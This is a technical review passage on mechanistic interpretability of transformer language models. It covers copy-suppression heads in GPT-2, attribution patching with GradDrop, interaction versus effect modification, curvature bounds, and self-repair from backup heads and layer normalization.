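1. Earlier components predict that a token already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream. Its query matches the key at the earlier "love", so it attends to that position.
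3. The head writes a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love".

This makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable. In the IOI task, the word the model is about to copy happens to be the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 responds by attending to "Mary", which lowers the logit of "Mary", though not by enough to change the model's top choice.

If this account is right, the head should do less harm when the name movers make a weaker prediction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a result of this kind when they ablated S-inhibition head 8.6, which helps direct the name movers to "Mary". The noising effects of heads 10.7 and 11.10 shrank by about half, to −0.62 and −0.41. (With the name movers themselves ablated, the effect of head 10.7 changes sign.)

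McDougall and colleagues support each step with evidence from the weights. To test the third step, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token would put its own logit among the ten that fell most. On real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

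For the second step, McDougall and colleagues built a query from the direction that represents predicting a given token and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. The best match was the same token 95.72% of the time. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to convert the final residual stream into logits, so the head might simply have been matching similar vectors. As a control, they built the queries from input tokens instead of predictions, and the matches were much weaker.

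They also checked how often the whole sequence occurs in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of cases where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In 80% of the sampled cases, a token from the context was among the model's top ten predictions when the head received its input, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and had one of the ten logits that fell most.

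Their last test measured how much of the head's behavior this mechanism explains. For each attended token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only if the token was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected to come next. They removed the rest of the head's output and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

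effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head's direct contribution mean-ablated)

The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where mean ablation changed the predictions most. Both figures cover the head's direct path to the logits, which accounts for most of its effect on the model's loss. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head activates or how strongly, and they found that their idealized queries only partly match the head's actual queries.

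Other heads also perform copy suppression. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that matched predictions to earlier tokens most clearly were among the three most negative heads on the IOI task. McDougall and colleagues also found weaker cases in the Pythia model family.

### Does the head suppress falsehoods or copies?

Francesco Ortu and colleagues had described heads 10.7 and 11.10 in nearly the opposite way. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat the falsehood or give the true answer, and these two heads push it toward the true answer.

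In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments and tested whether the heads recognize and suppress false statements or suppress any copied answer. When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention to the falsehood by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 5,274 of 10,000 prompts, up from 412, but both explanations predict an improvement.

They then replaced the falsehood in each prompt with the truth and found that the heads suppress true copies as well as false ones. The share of correct answers dropped below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. If the heads targeted only falsehoods, this boost should have had little effect. Pythia-6.9B, with its own set of truth-favoring heads, also fell below 70% at the higher setting, mostly because it answered "the" or "also".

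The gain on false prompts also depended on whether another source of the true answer was available. In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the true answer appears inside the subject of the sentence. With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. On 45% of those others, it gave neither the true answer nor the inserted false one, so suppressing the false answer evidently wasn't always enough to produce the true one.

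The sign of a component's effect therefore depends on which behavior the researcher measures. Head 10.7 suppresses copying, so it works against the right answer in the IOI task, where copying is correct, and favors the right answer in the false-statement task, where copying is wrong.

### Why training might produce suppressors

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average loss on all its training text, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A component that hurts performance on IOI sentences can still lower the average loss. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2's loss on OpenWebText.

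They discuss three possible reasons why such heads form. The first is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and the one it favors is right 95% of the time. If the favored token's logit is higher by 5, its probability is 99.3% and the average loss is about 0.26. If another component reduces the difference to 3, the probability falls to 95.3% and the average loss to about 0.20. The loss rises slightly when the favored token is right but falls much more when it is wrong. Wang and colleagues had guessed at a similar explanation when they first described the negative name movers.

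Measurements on the trained model fit this explanation. Most heads make GPT-2's predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, but head 10.7 has the opposite effect on both and stands out from all the others. However, McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfidence to underconfidence. This conflicts with the calibration result, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident.

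The second possible reason is that later heads learn to correct crude copying by earlier ones. A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so early heads may learn to copy words indiscriminately. Without correction, this could produce mistakes like "All's fair in love and love." This would also explain why head 10.7 targets words from the context, which a general need for lower confidence would not. But an attention head can only attend to tokens in the context, so repeated words may just be the overconfident predictions that it can most easily detect.

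The third reason applies to models that use one matrix for both input and output, as GPT-2 does. In these models, the direct path from the input embedding to the logits tends to predict that the current token will repeat, and a negative head could cancel this tendency. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models use separate matrices and still show some copy suppression. But it might help explain why the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in models with a shared matrix.

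The first two explanations are compatible, since correcting excessive copying would also improve calibration. All of this evidence comes from trained models, and a component's present effect may not be the reason it formed. McDougall and colleagues suggest examining saved copies of a model from different stages of training to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying heads.

### When opposing paths cancel

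A single component can also suppress its own effect, when its influence through later layers opposes its direct effect on the logits. If the direct effect is +2 and the effect through later layers is −1.9, patching the component gives a total effect of +0.1, so it looks unimportant even though both effects matter.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied how such cancellation affects attribution patching (AtP), a fast approximation to activation patching. Patching every component separately is often too expensive. In Chinchilla, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves about 2.7 billion separate neuron activations. AtP uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the outcome changes as each activation changes:

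estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of the outcome in the clean run

Computing this estimate for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues use it to choose which components to test with actual activation patching.

Cancellation makes small errors in the estimate much more serious. Suppose a component's true direct effect is +10 and its effect through later layers is −9, for a total of +1. If AtP overestimates the size of the second effect by 11%, the estimated total is about 0.01, and the component drops to the bottom of the list.

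Their improved method, AtP*, includes a correction called GradDrop. It repeats the gradient calculation once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value, so that it cannot respond to the patched component. For a model with L layers:

GradDrop estimate = (1 / (L − 1)) × sum over layers of |estimated effect with that layer's output held fixed|

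In a four-layer model, a component in the first layer might have a direct effect of +2 and an effect of −2 through the third layer. Ordinary AtP gives an estimate of 0. Holding the third layer fixed gives 2, while holding the second or fourth layer fixed gives 0. When the component's own layer is fixed, none of its effect passes through. The final estimate is 2/3, which is large enough for the researcher to notice the component. This method requires one extra backward pass per layer.

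Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a pair of prompts about cities and their countries. GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three important neurons that AtP had ranked too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, so other paths must have canceled most of the direct effect. The median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

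GradDrop is less useful for finding components whose true total effect is close to zero. It can give them a high estimate, but they would then be classed as false alarms in the next stage, which is ordinary activation patching. A researcher looking for opposing paths has to follow up the high estimates before that stage, for example by patching with individual later layers held fixed. Because GradDrop uses absolute values, the estimate also does not show which path helps and which one suppresses.

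Effects can also cancel across prompts. Campregher and colleagues measured each head's direct contribution to the difference between the false and true answers' logits in Pythia-6.9B. Head 24.5 pushes toward the false answer when the answer is a location and toward the true one when it is a language. Its average contribution is only 0.03, but the standard deviation is 0.78. AtP reduces this problem by taking absolute values before averaging over prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because paths that cancel on one prompt pair often don't cancel on another.

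### Late suppression in character counting

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report suppression in a task that the models usually fail. They asked small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B almost always answered "1".

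The models' activations nevertheless contain the right count. A linear classifier predicted it from the residual stream at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even on words it was not trained on. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information is lost between the two positions.

Datta and colleagues converted the residual stream at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model ended there, and tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the last MLP layer by about 8. In Llama 3.2-3B, the last MLP layer added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the late widening. They conclude that a few late components override a correct signal, and they found the same pattern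 in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The evidence for suppression is weaker here than for head 10.7. The gap was calculated only on prompts that the model got wrong, which favors finding components that push away from the right answer. A layer that raised the logit of "1" on every prompt would look like a suppressor when the answer was 2 or 3, and like a helpful component when it was 1. That layer would have a fixed preference for "1", unlike head 10.7, which detects a particular prediction and lowers it.

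Activation patching could help separate the two, because a preference that is the same on both prompts has no patching effect. Datta and colleagues found a head in Qwen2.5-3B with a consistently negative denoising effect, about −10% to −15% of the difference between the clean and corrupted outcomes. They place it in the final layer but label it L32H4, although the model has 36 layers. For patching, they selected pairs where the model favored the right answer on the clean prompt, so this result and the widening gap come from different kinds of prompts. Noising the same head would show whether its effect stays negative when the bypass is clean.

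## Effect modification: when a component's effect depends on its context

Head 11.10 lowers the logit difference whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. Many other components help in one context but do little, or even harm, in another. The context can be the state of the other components, which a researcher can set directly, or the prompt, which usually differs from other prompts in many ways at once. Epidemiologists distinguish these two cases because they support different conclusions.

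### Interaction and effect modification

In an interaction, the effect of one intervention depends on a second intervention. In effect modification, the effect of a single intervention differs between groups of cases. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, defines both formally. Suppose a researcher sets a variable E to e₁ or e₀ and a variable Q to q₁ or q₀, and Y(e, q) is the average outcome. E and Q interact if:

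Y(e₁, q₁) − Y(e₀, q₁) ≠ Y(e₁, q₀) − Y(e₀, q₀)

To study effect modification, the researcher changes only E and sorts the cases into two groups by Q, a property they already have. Q modifies the effect of E if changing E from e₀ to e₁ has a different average effect in the two groups.

Effect modification and interaction can each occur without the other. VanderWeele imagines a drug whose effect on blood pressure depends on a gene that is also associated with hair color. The drug's average effect differs by hair color, so hair color is an effect modifier. But dyeing someone's hair would not change the drug's effect on them, so the drug and hair color do not interact.

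In his example of the reverse, a weight-loss drug for children interacts with exercise, but exercise is not an effect modifier. The active children eat more sugar, and sugar weakens the drug. If a researcher made all the children exercise, the drug would lower their average weight by 12 units, compared with 7 if none of them exercised. But if the researcher doesn't change how much the children exercise, the drug lowers average weight by 10 units in both the active and inactive groups, because the extra sugar weakens the drug's effect as much as exercise strengthens it.

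Activation patching allows both kinds of comparison. If a researcher noises one head in the intact model and again in a model where another head already has its corrupted value, any difference between the two effects is an interaction, because the researcher set both heads. The mediated interaction is also an interaction in this sense, with the whole bypass as the second variable. If the researcher instead compares a head's effect on two sentence templates, the difference is effect modification. The templates may differ in length, wording and the order of the names, and the template label, like hair color, could be a stand-in for any of these. To find out which one matters, the researcher has to change one feature and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

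VanderWeele notes that people often use "effect modification" and "interaction" interchangeably, and that one could reasonably call an interaction "effect modification by intervention". In that broad sense, effect modification covers how a component's effect depends on other components as well as on the prompt.

### Sign reversal and milder patterns

An effect can depend on context without changing sign. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reports data in which exposure to asbestos raises the risk of lung cancer from 0.11% to 0.67% in nonsmokers and from 0.95% to 4.50% in smokers. The risk rises in both groups, but by 0.56 percentage points in nonsmokers and 3.55 points in smokers.

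When an effect's sign differs between contexts, epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction. *Association of Alcohol Consumption and Helicobacter pylori Infection* (Paunio et al., 1994) reported one in 451 Finnish military personnel with stomach complaints. Among young adults, the odds of infection with this stomach bacterium were 5.32 times as high in heavy drinkers as in nondrinkers. Among older people, those who drank more were less likely to be infected. Averaged over all ages, the association could be close to zero.

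This study shows an association between alcohol and infection that reverses with age. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite it as a case where alcohol causes infection in younger people and prevents it in older ones, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The researchers assigned neither alcohol nor age, they relied on questionnaires for drinking habits, and the 95% confidence interval for the young heavy drinkers runs from 1.09 to 25.95. Even if the association with alcohol is causal, age is only a grouping variable here, so the result would be effect modification and not interaction in VanderWeele's strict sense.

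The IOI circuit contains the full range of patterns. The two columns show Vaidvanathan and colleagues' measurements of each head's effect with a corrupted bypass and with a clean bypass.

| Pattern | Head | Denoising effect (corrupted bypass) | Noising effect (clean bypass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same effect | Negative name mover 11.10 | −0.849 | −0.828 |
| Same sign, different size | S-inhibition head 8.10 | +0.254 | +0.960 |
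| Effect in one context only | Previous-token head 4.11 | +0.001 | +0.451 |
| Opposite signs | Duplicate-token head 0.1 | −0.142 | +0.181 |

How an effect's size differs between contexts depends partly on the scale used. Asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 in nonsmokers and 4.7 in smokers, so its relative effect is larger in nonsmokers even though its absolute effect is larger in smokers. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, which makes the mere presence of an interaction fairly uninteresting. A sign reversal is harder to dismiss because, for a single pair of prompts, converting the logit difference to any other measure that rises with it preserves the sign of both effects. The sign of an effect averaged over many pairs can change under such a conversion.

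### Heads that change sign when other heads change

Six of the 26 heads in the circuit have average noising and denoising effects of opposite sign. In four of them, at least one of the two effects is smaller than 0.03 in magnitude, so the reversal hardly matters. The other two, head 0.1 and name mover 9.6, show clear reversals, in opposite directions.

Head 0.1 helps when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt and hurts when it is processing the corrupted one. It helps in the clean run because the S-inhibition heads rely on the repetition signal it provides. It may hurt in the corrupted run because its clean output also carries some information about the name "John" itself, which would favor the wrong answer where neither original name normally appears. Path patching could test this explanation.

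Comparing only two backgrounds can miss a sign reversal, as backup head 11.2 shows. Its denoising effect is −0.361, its noising effect is −0.359, and its mediated interaction is +0.002. These values fit an additive suppressor better than those of either negative name mover do. But noising all three name movers first changes its noising effect to +0.24. A mediated interaction of zero shows only that the effect is the same when the bypass is entirely clean and when it is entirely corrupted. A bypass that is clean except for corrupted name movers is a third state, which neither of the usual measurements includes.

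Noising 9.9, the strongest name mover, is not enough on its own to produce this reversal. It changes the effect of head 11.2 by only 0.008, with a confidence interval that includes zero, so a researcher who tested 11.2 only against 9.9 would have missed the reversal.

The effect of negative name mover 10.7 also changes sign when all three name movers are noised, from −1.25 to +0.27. Wang and colleagues had seen the same reversal in their knockout experiment. Copy suppression explains why the head does less harm once the name movers no longer predict "Mary". For its effect to become positive, the head must also lower "John" more than "Mary", which would make sense if "John" is now the stronger prediction at that point in the network.

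These reversals could happen because later layers respond differently to the same output, or because the head's own output changes. Both are possible because heads 11.2 and 10.7 recompute their output after the name movers in earlier layers change. For head 11.2, a change in its own output is more likely. It is in the last layer, so only one MLP layer and the final normalization come after it, and its tiny mediated interaction suggests that they respond to its output in much the same way on both prompts. A researcher could check by noising the name movers while holding head 11.2 at its clean-run output. If its effect returned to about −0.36, the reversal must have come from the change in the head's output.

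### Interaction as curvature

In the mediated interaction, the component takes the same two values in both backgrounds, so any difference in its effect must come from the downstream computation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction measures how curved this computation is.

Let z be the residual stream just after the component writes to it, and let Ψ(z) be the outcome that the later layers produce from z. Let z' be the value of z on the corrupted prompt. Switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the component's output by a vector δM and the bypass by a vector δB. The values of z in the four runs from the mediation formulas are then the corners of a parallelogram: z', z' + δM, z' + δB and z' + δM + δB.

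mediated interaction = [Ψ(z' + δM + δB) − Ψ(z' + δB)] − [Ψ(z' + δM) − Ψ(z')]

The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. Both follow the outcome along the direction δM, but from different starting points. The proof has three steps:

1. Write each effect as the sum of many small changes in the outcome as the component moves gradually from its corrupted to its clean value. Each small change depends on the slope of Ψ in the direction δM.
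2. Subtract the two sums. What remains is the difference in slope between the clean and the corrupted bypass.
3. Write that difference as a sum of small changes too, this time as the bypass moves gradually along δB. The rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative.

The result is an average of the second derivative over the parallelogram:

mediated interaction = δMᵀ H̄ δB

H̄ is the averaged Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of Ψ. The formula requires Ψ to be smooth, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the usual parts of a transformer, such as softmax attention, GELU activations and layer normalization, meet this requirement. It also gives an upper bound:

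|mediated interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ · ‖δB‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram)

Here ‖δM‖ and ‖δB‖ are the lengths of the two changes, and the largest curvature is the largest second derivative in any direction.

A one-dimensional example shows how curvature can reverse a sign. Suppose Ψ(z) = 4z − z², which rises until z = 2 and then falls. Let z' = 0, δM = 1 and δB = 2. The outcome is 0 on the corrupted prompt, 3 in the denoised run, 4 in the noised run and 3 on the clean prompt. The denoising effect is +3 and the noising effect is 3 − 4 = −1. The interaction is −4, which equals δM times the constant second derivative times δB, or 1 × (−2) × 2. The component adds the same amount to the stream in the denoised and clean runs, but in the clean run the bypass has already brought the stream to the peak, so the component's contribution lowers the outcome.

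The sign reverses only if the interaction has the opposite sign to the denoising effect and is larger in size. If the upper bound on the interaction's size is smaller than the size of the denoising effect, a reversal is impossible. The bound depends on the largest curvature, which is hard to calculate in a real transformer, and the four runs already give the interaction exactly. The bound is therefore mainly useful for explaining which conditions keep interactions small.

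Vaidvanathan and colleagues list two conditions, either of which makes the interaction exactly zero: the change of prompt leaves the component or its bypass unchanged, or the effects of moving the component and moving the bypass add within the parallelogram, as they do when Ψ is linear plus a constant there. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The formula averages the curvature, so positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that the later layers are linear.

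Similar prompts keep the changes in both the component and the bypass small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this explains why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal noising and denoising effects in their 2020 gender bias study, where the two prompts differed only in "she" and "he". The change in the bypass matters more for sign reversals. If only the component's change is small, both patching effects and the interaction shrink roughly in proportion, so the signs can still differ.

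Ghassami derives a similar bound for studies of people. The gap between the natural and interventional direct effects is small if the treatment's effect varies little with the mediator, or if the treatment hardly changes the mediator's distribution. The two effects are equal if there is no additive interaction.

### Testing the result, and its limits as evidence of mechanism

Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked the prediction about distance on six IOI heads with different roles. They moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value and measured the interaction at points in between. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, and was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6. Any smooth function would behave this way over very short distances, but the pattern held over the whole range, so the average curvature between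 the two values must have stayed fairly stable. The test did not vary the distance moved by the bypass.

They also measured interactions in models built with Tracr, which compiles human-written programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to test methods for finding circuits because the correct mechanism is known. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. In the other 30, nearly half of the combinations of component and input pair where patching changed the output still had zero interaction.

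This is because Tracr stores each program variable in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that component's output with another quantity that also differs between the prompts, such as by comparing two counts. GPT-2 does not separate variables this way, so a method that works well on compiled models may never have been tested on the interactions that make noising and denoising disagree in ordinary language models.

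An interaction is also weak evidence about how two components are connected. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with the first alone, 0.05% with the second alone and 0.10% with both. This is 0.04 percentage points more than an additive model predicts, although neither exposure affects what the other does. The interaction arises only because the disease requires both stages.

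Two heads can interact in the same way without either reading the other's output, if a later layer combines their contributions nonlinearly. Showing that one head depends on another requires tracing the connection between them, as Wang and colleagues did with path patching.

### Variation across prompts

All the effects of IOI heads above are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. These averages are precise, but the effects vary widely from pair to pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across pairs is larger than the absolute value of its average. Their confidence intervals imply that the four exceptions are name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, the heads with the largest denoising effects.

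An average can therefore hide effects of opposite sign, as it did for head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B. Name mover 10.0 has an average effect of +0.821 with a standard deviation of about 1.05, so if its effects were normally distributed, it would be harmful in roughly one corrupted run in five. For head 0.1, the standard deviations are about 0.34 for denoising and 0.40 for noising, each more than twice the size of the corresponding average. The reversal of its average effect is well established, but it need not occur on a typical pair.

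A large spread does not prove that signs differ, however. Suppose a head has an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and no effect on the rest. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, though the effect is never negative. Ten of the 22 heads also have an average denoising effect of 0.03 or less in size, so almost any variation would exceed the average. Reporting the shares of prompts with positive and negative effects would show whether the signs differ. If both shares are substantial, the next step is to look for a feature of the prompts that predicts the sign.

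### Grouping prompts by what the model did

The choice of grouping variable can create a reversal. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why language models often use a word after being told not to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as "The capital of France is", both with and without an instruction to avoid the expected word. Rana counted a failure if the model used the forbidden word despite the instruction when it chose the most probable token at every step, which happened on 624 questions.

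To find where the instruction takes effect, Rana patched 250 of these prompts, copying the residual stream at the last position from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time. The patch replaces the whole stream at that position, so the instruction can still affect the output only through information that later layers read from other positions. The table shows the change in the probability of the forbidden word.

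| Layers | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | Less than 0.01 in size | Less than 0.01 in size |
| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

Undoing the instruction's effect in the late layers made the forbidden word more likely in successes and less likely in failures. Rana concludes that these layers carry an effect of the instruction that suppresses the word in successes and promotes it in failures.

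The values for layer 27 can't support this conclusion. Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so replacing the stream there reproduces the output of the run without the instruction. The +0.38 is therefore the average amount by which the instruction lowered the word's probability in successes, which a researcher could calculate without patching.

Grouping prompts into failures and successes also makes opposite signs more likely. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.5 without the instruction, and the instruction moves it to 0.9 on half of the prompts and to 0.1 on the other half by chance. The prompts at 0.9 count as failures and those at 0.1 as successes. Undoing the instruction then changes the probability by −0.4 in failures and by +0.4 in successes, even though the prompts don't differ systematically.

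VanderWeele's definition of effect modification requires that the treatment not affect the grouping variable. Grouping by success and failure doesn't meet this requirement, because the instruction affects both. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial can compare the drug's effect in older and younger patients, but not in patients who recovered and patients who didn't, since the drug may have affected recovery.

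Rana acknowledges that part of the gap between successes and failures follows from the definition, but argues that its sign change at low probabilities does not. Among the 1,004 prompts where the word had a probability below 0.2 without the instruction, the instruction raised that probability by an average of 0.41 in failures. But a failure requires the forbidden word to become the model's top choice, which usually takes a probability above 0.2, so nearly every failure in this group must show an increase. The definition does not guarantee that such failures exist, however, and the 62 that occurred are good evidence that naming a word can sometimes make the model use it.

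The negative sign for failures also depends on which prompts Rana patched. The sample had equal numbers of prompts from five ranges of the word's original probability, so the top range, 0.8 and above, supplied about 20% of the patched failures. In the full dataset, that range accounts for 70% of failures, and the instruction lowered the word's probability in those failures by 0.19 on average, which was not enough to prevent them. A rough calculation from Rana's averages suggests that weighting the ranges by their actual number of failures would change the last-layer value from between −0.11 and −0.14 to about +0.07. The instruction raised the word's probability in only 27% of all 624 failures.

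Rana's comparison of individual layers has a similar problem. The last MLP layer adds more to the forbidden word's logit in failures (12.4) than in successes (9.7). But the contributions of all the layers add up to the final logit, which tends to be higher in failures because of how Rana defined failures, so some component had to contribute more in failures.

The earlier layers provide better evidence, because the definition of failure doesn't specify when an effect should appear. Patching already has its full effect at layers 24 and 25 in failures, but has little effect until layer 26 in successes. This suggests that most of the suppression reaches the last position only in the final two layers, so after an earlier patch those layers can read the instruction from other positions and suppress the word again. Rana's layer-by-layer estimates of the word's probability fit this explanation, since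 in successes they peak around layer 25 and then fall.

A fairer test of opposite effects would group the prompts by something the instruction cannot change, such as the word's probability without the instruction. Alternatively, a researcher could sort prompts into successes and failures using one wording of the instruction, then run the patching experiment with a different wording. Chance differences in how the model responds to the first wording would no longer determine the sign of the effect measured with the second.

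## Backup components and self-repair

Self-repair can make important components look unimportant. For example, ablating all three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference by only 5%. If later components more than make up for the loss, a helpful component can even look harmful.

### Loss and compensation

Noising a component that writes to the logits changes the outcome in two ways. The component's own contribution shrinks or disappears, which is the direct loss. Later components then receive a different residual stream and change their contributions too, which is the compensation.

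noising effect = direct loss − compensation

Suppose the direct loss is 1:

| Compensation | Noising effect | Apparent role of the component |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | Minor |
| 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | None |
| 1.3 | 1 − 1.3 = −0.3 | Harmful |

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, calculate the direct loss with the final normalization held at its clean scale and count the rest of the change in the outcome as self-repair. The formula is therefore true by definition, and "compensation" can be a poor name for the remainder. For example, induction head 5.5 acts at the second "John", not at the end of the sentence, so it has almost no direct contribution to lose. Its noising effect of +1.082 must come from later heads that no longer receive its signal. The formula counts this effect as a compensation of about −1.08, which Rushing and Nanda call "breakage".

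Suppression and overcompensation both produce a negative noising effect, but the direct loss is negative in suppression and positive in overcompensation. Negative name mover 10.7 has a negative direct loss because it writes against "Mary". Name mover 9.6 writes in favor of "Mary", so its direct loss should be positive, yet its noising effect is −0.473. The compensation must therefore exceed the loss.

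### The Hydra effect in whole layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured loss and compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The outcome was the logit of the model's most probable next token minus the average logit over the vocabulary. They ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements for each.

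In most layers, and on most prompts, an ablation did less damage than the direct loss. This was unexpected, because the ablation could also remove information that later layers use.

To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation, and found two responses. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute much more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. In the other response, late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the most probable token lowered it less after the ablation.

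Compensation followed the direct effect most closely in the middle and later layers. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the lost logit it restored. The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Past layer 13, the average compensation was always smaller than the loss.

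A toy model in the same paper separates the two responses. Let the output be y = x + f, where x is the component's value, normally u, and f is the later response.

- In erasure, f = −x. The later layer cancels whatever the component writes, so y is 0 with or without the component.
- In self-repair, f is 0 while the component works normally and u when it does not. The output is then u in both cases.

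Removing x has no effect in either circuit, but x never affected the output in the erasure circuit, while in the backup circuit it produced the whole output until the backup replaced it. An ablation alone can't distinguish the two. A researcher also has to check whether the later component started to help or only stopped interfering. The erasure circuit is an extreme case of the opposing paths that make attribution patching unreliable.

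### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on The Pile, a large collection of varied text. They tested models ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. Since a typical head matters on few tokens, they averaged its self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

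In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. For some heads with large direct effects in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the loss, so the correct token's logit rose.

Part of the compensation came from late MLP neurons that had been opposing the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this response. In over 40% of the selected cases for one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved differed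 between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

### Compensation from normalization

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in heads with no attention or MLP layers after them. The only remaining source of the repair was the final normalization, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length.

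A head with a large direct effect usually writes in roughly the same direction as other components that favor the same token. Replacing its output with an unrelated vector therefore tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything the other components wrote. Let S be the divisor in the clean run and S' the divisor after ablation. If no other component changes:

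noising effect = (S / S') × direct loss − (S / S' − 1) × clean outcome

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the direct loss is 0.5. If S / S' is 1.02, the noising effect is 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the loss. If the ratio is 1.04, the effect is 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08, and the head appears harmful.

The problem is much smaller for the logit difference, because the clean outcome in the formula is usually much smaller. With a clean logit difference of 3 and a ratio of 1.04, the noising effect is 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40. Rescaling alone can then reverse the sign only if the direct loss is below about 0.12.

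The ratio for one head in Pythia-160M was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models and layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough indication, because the calculation divides by direct effects that are sometimes tiny. To avoid extreme values, they used only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

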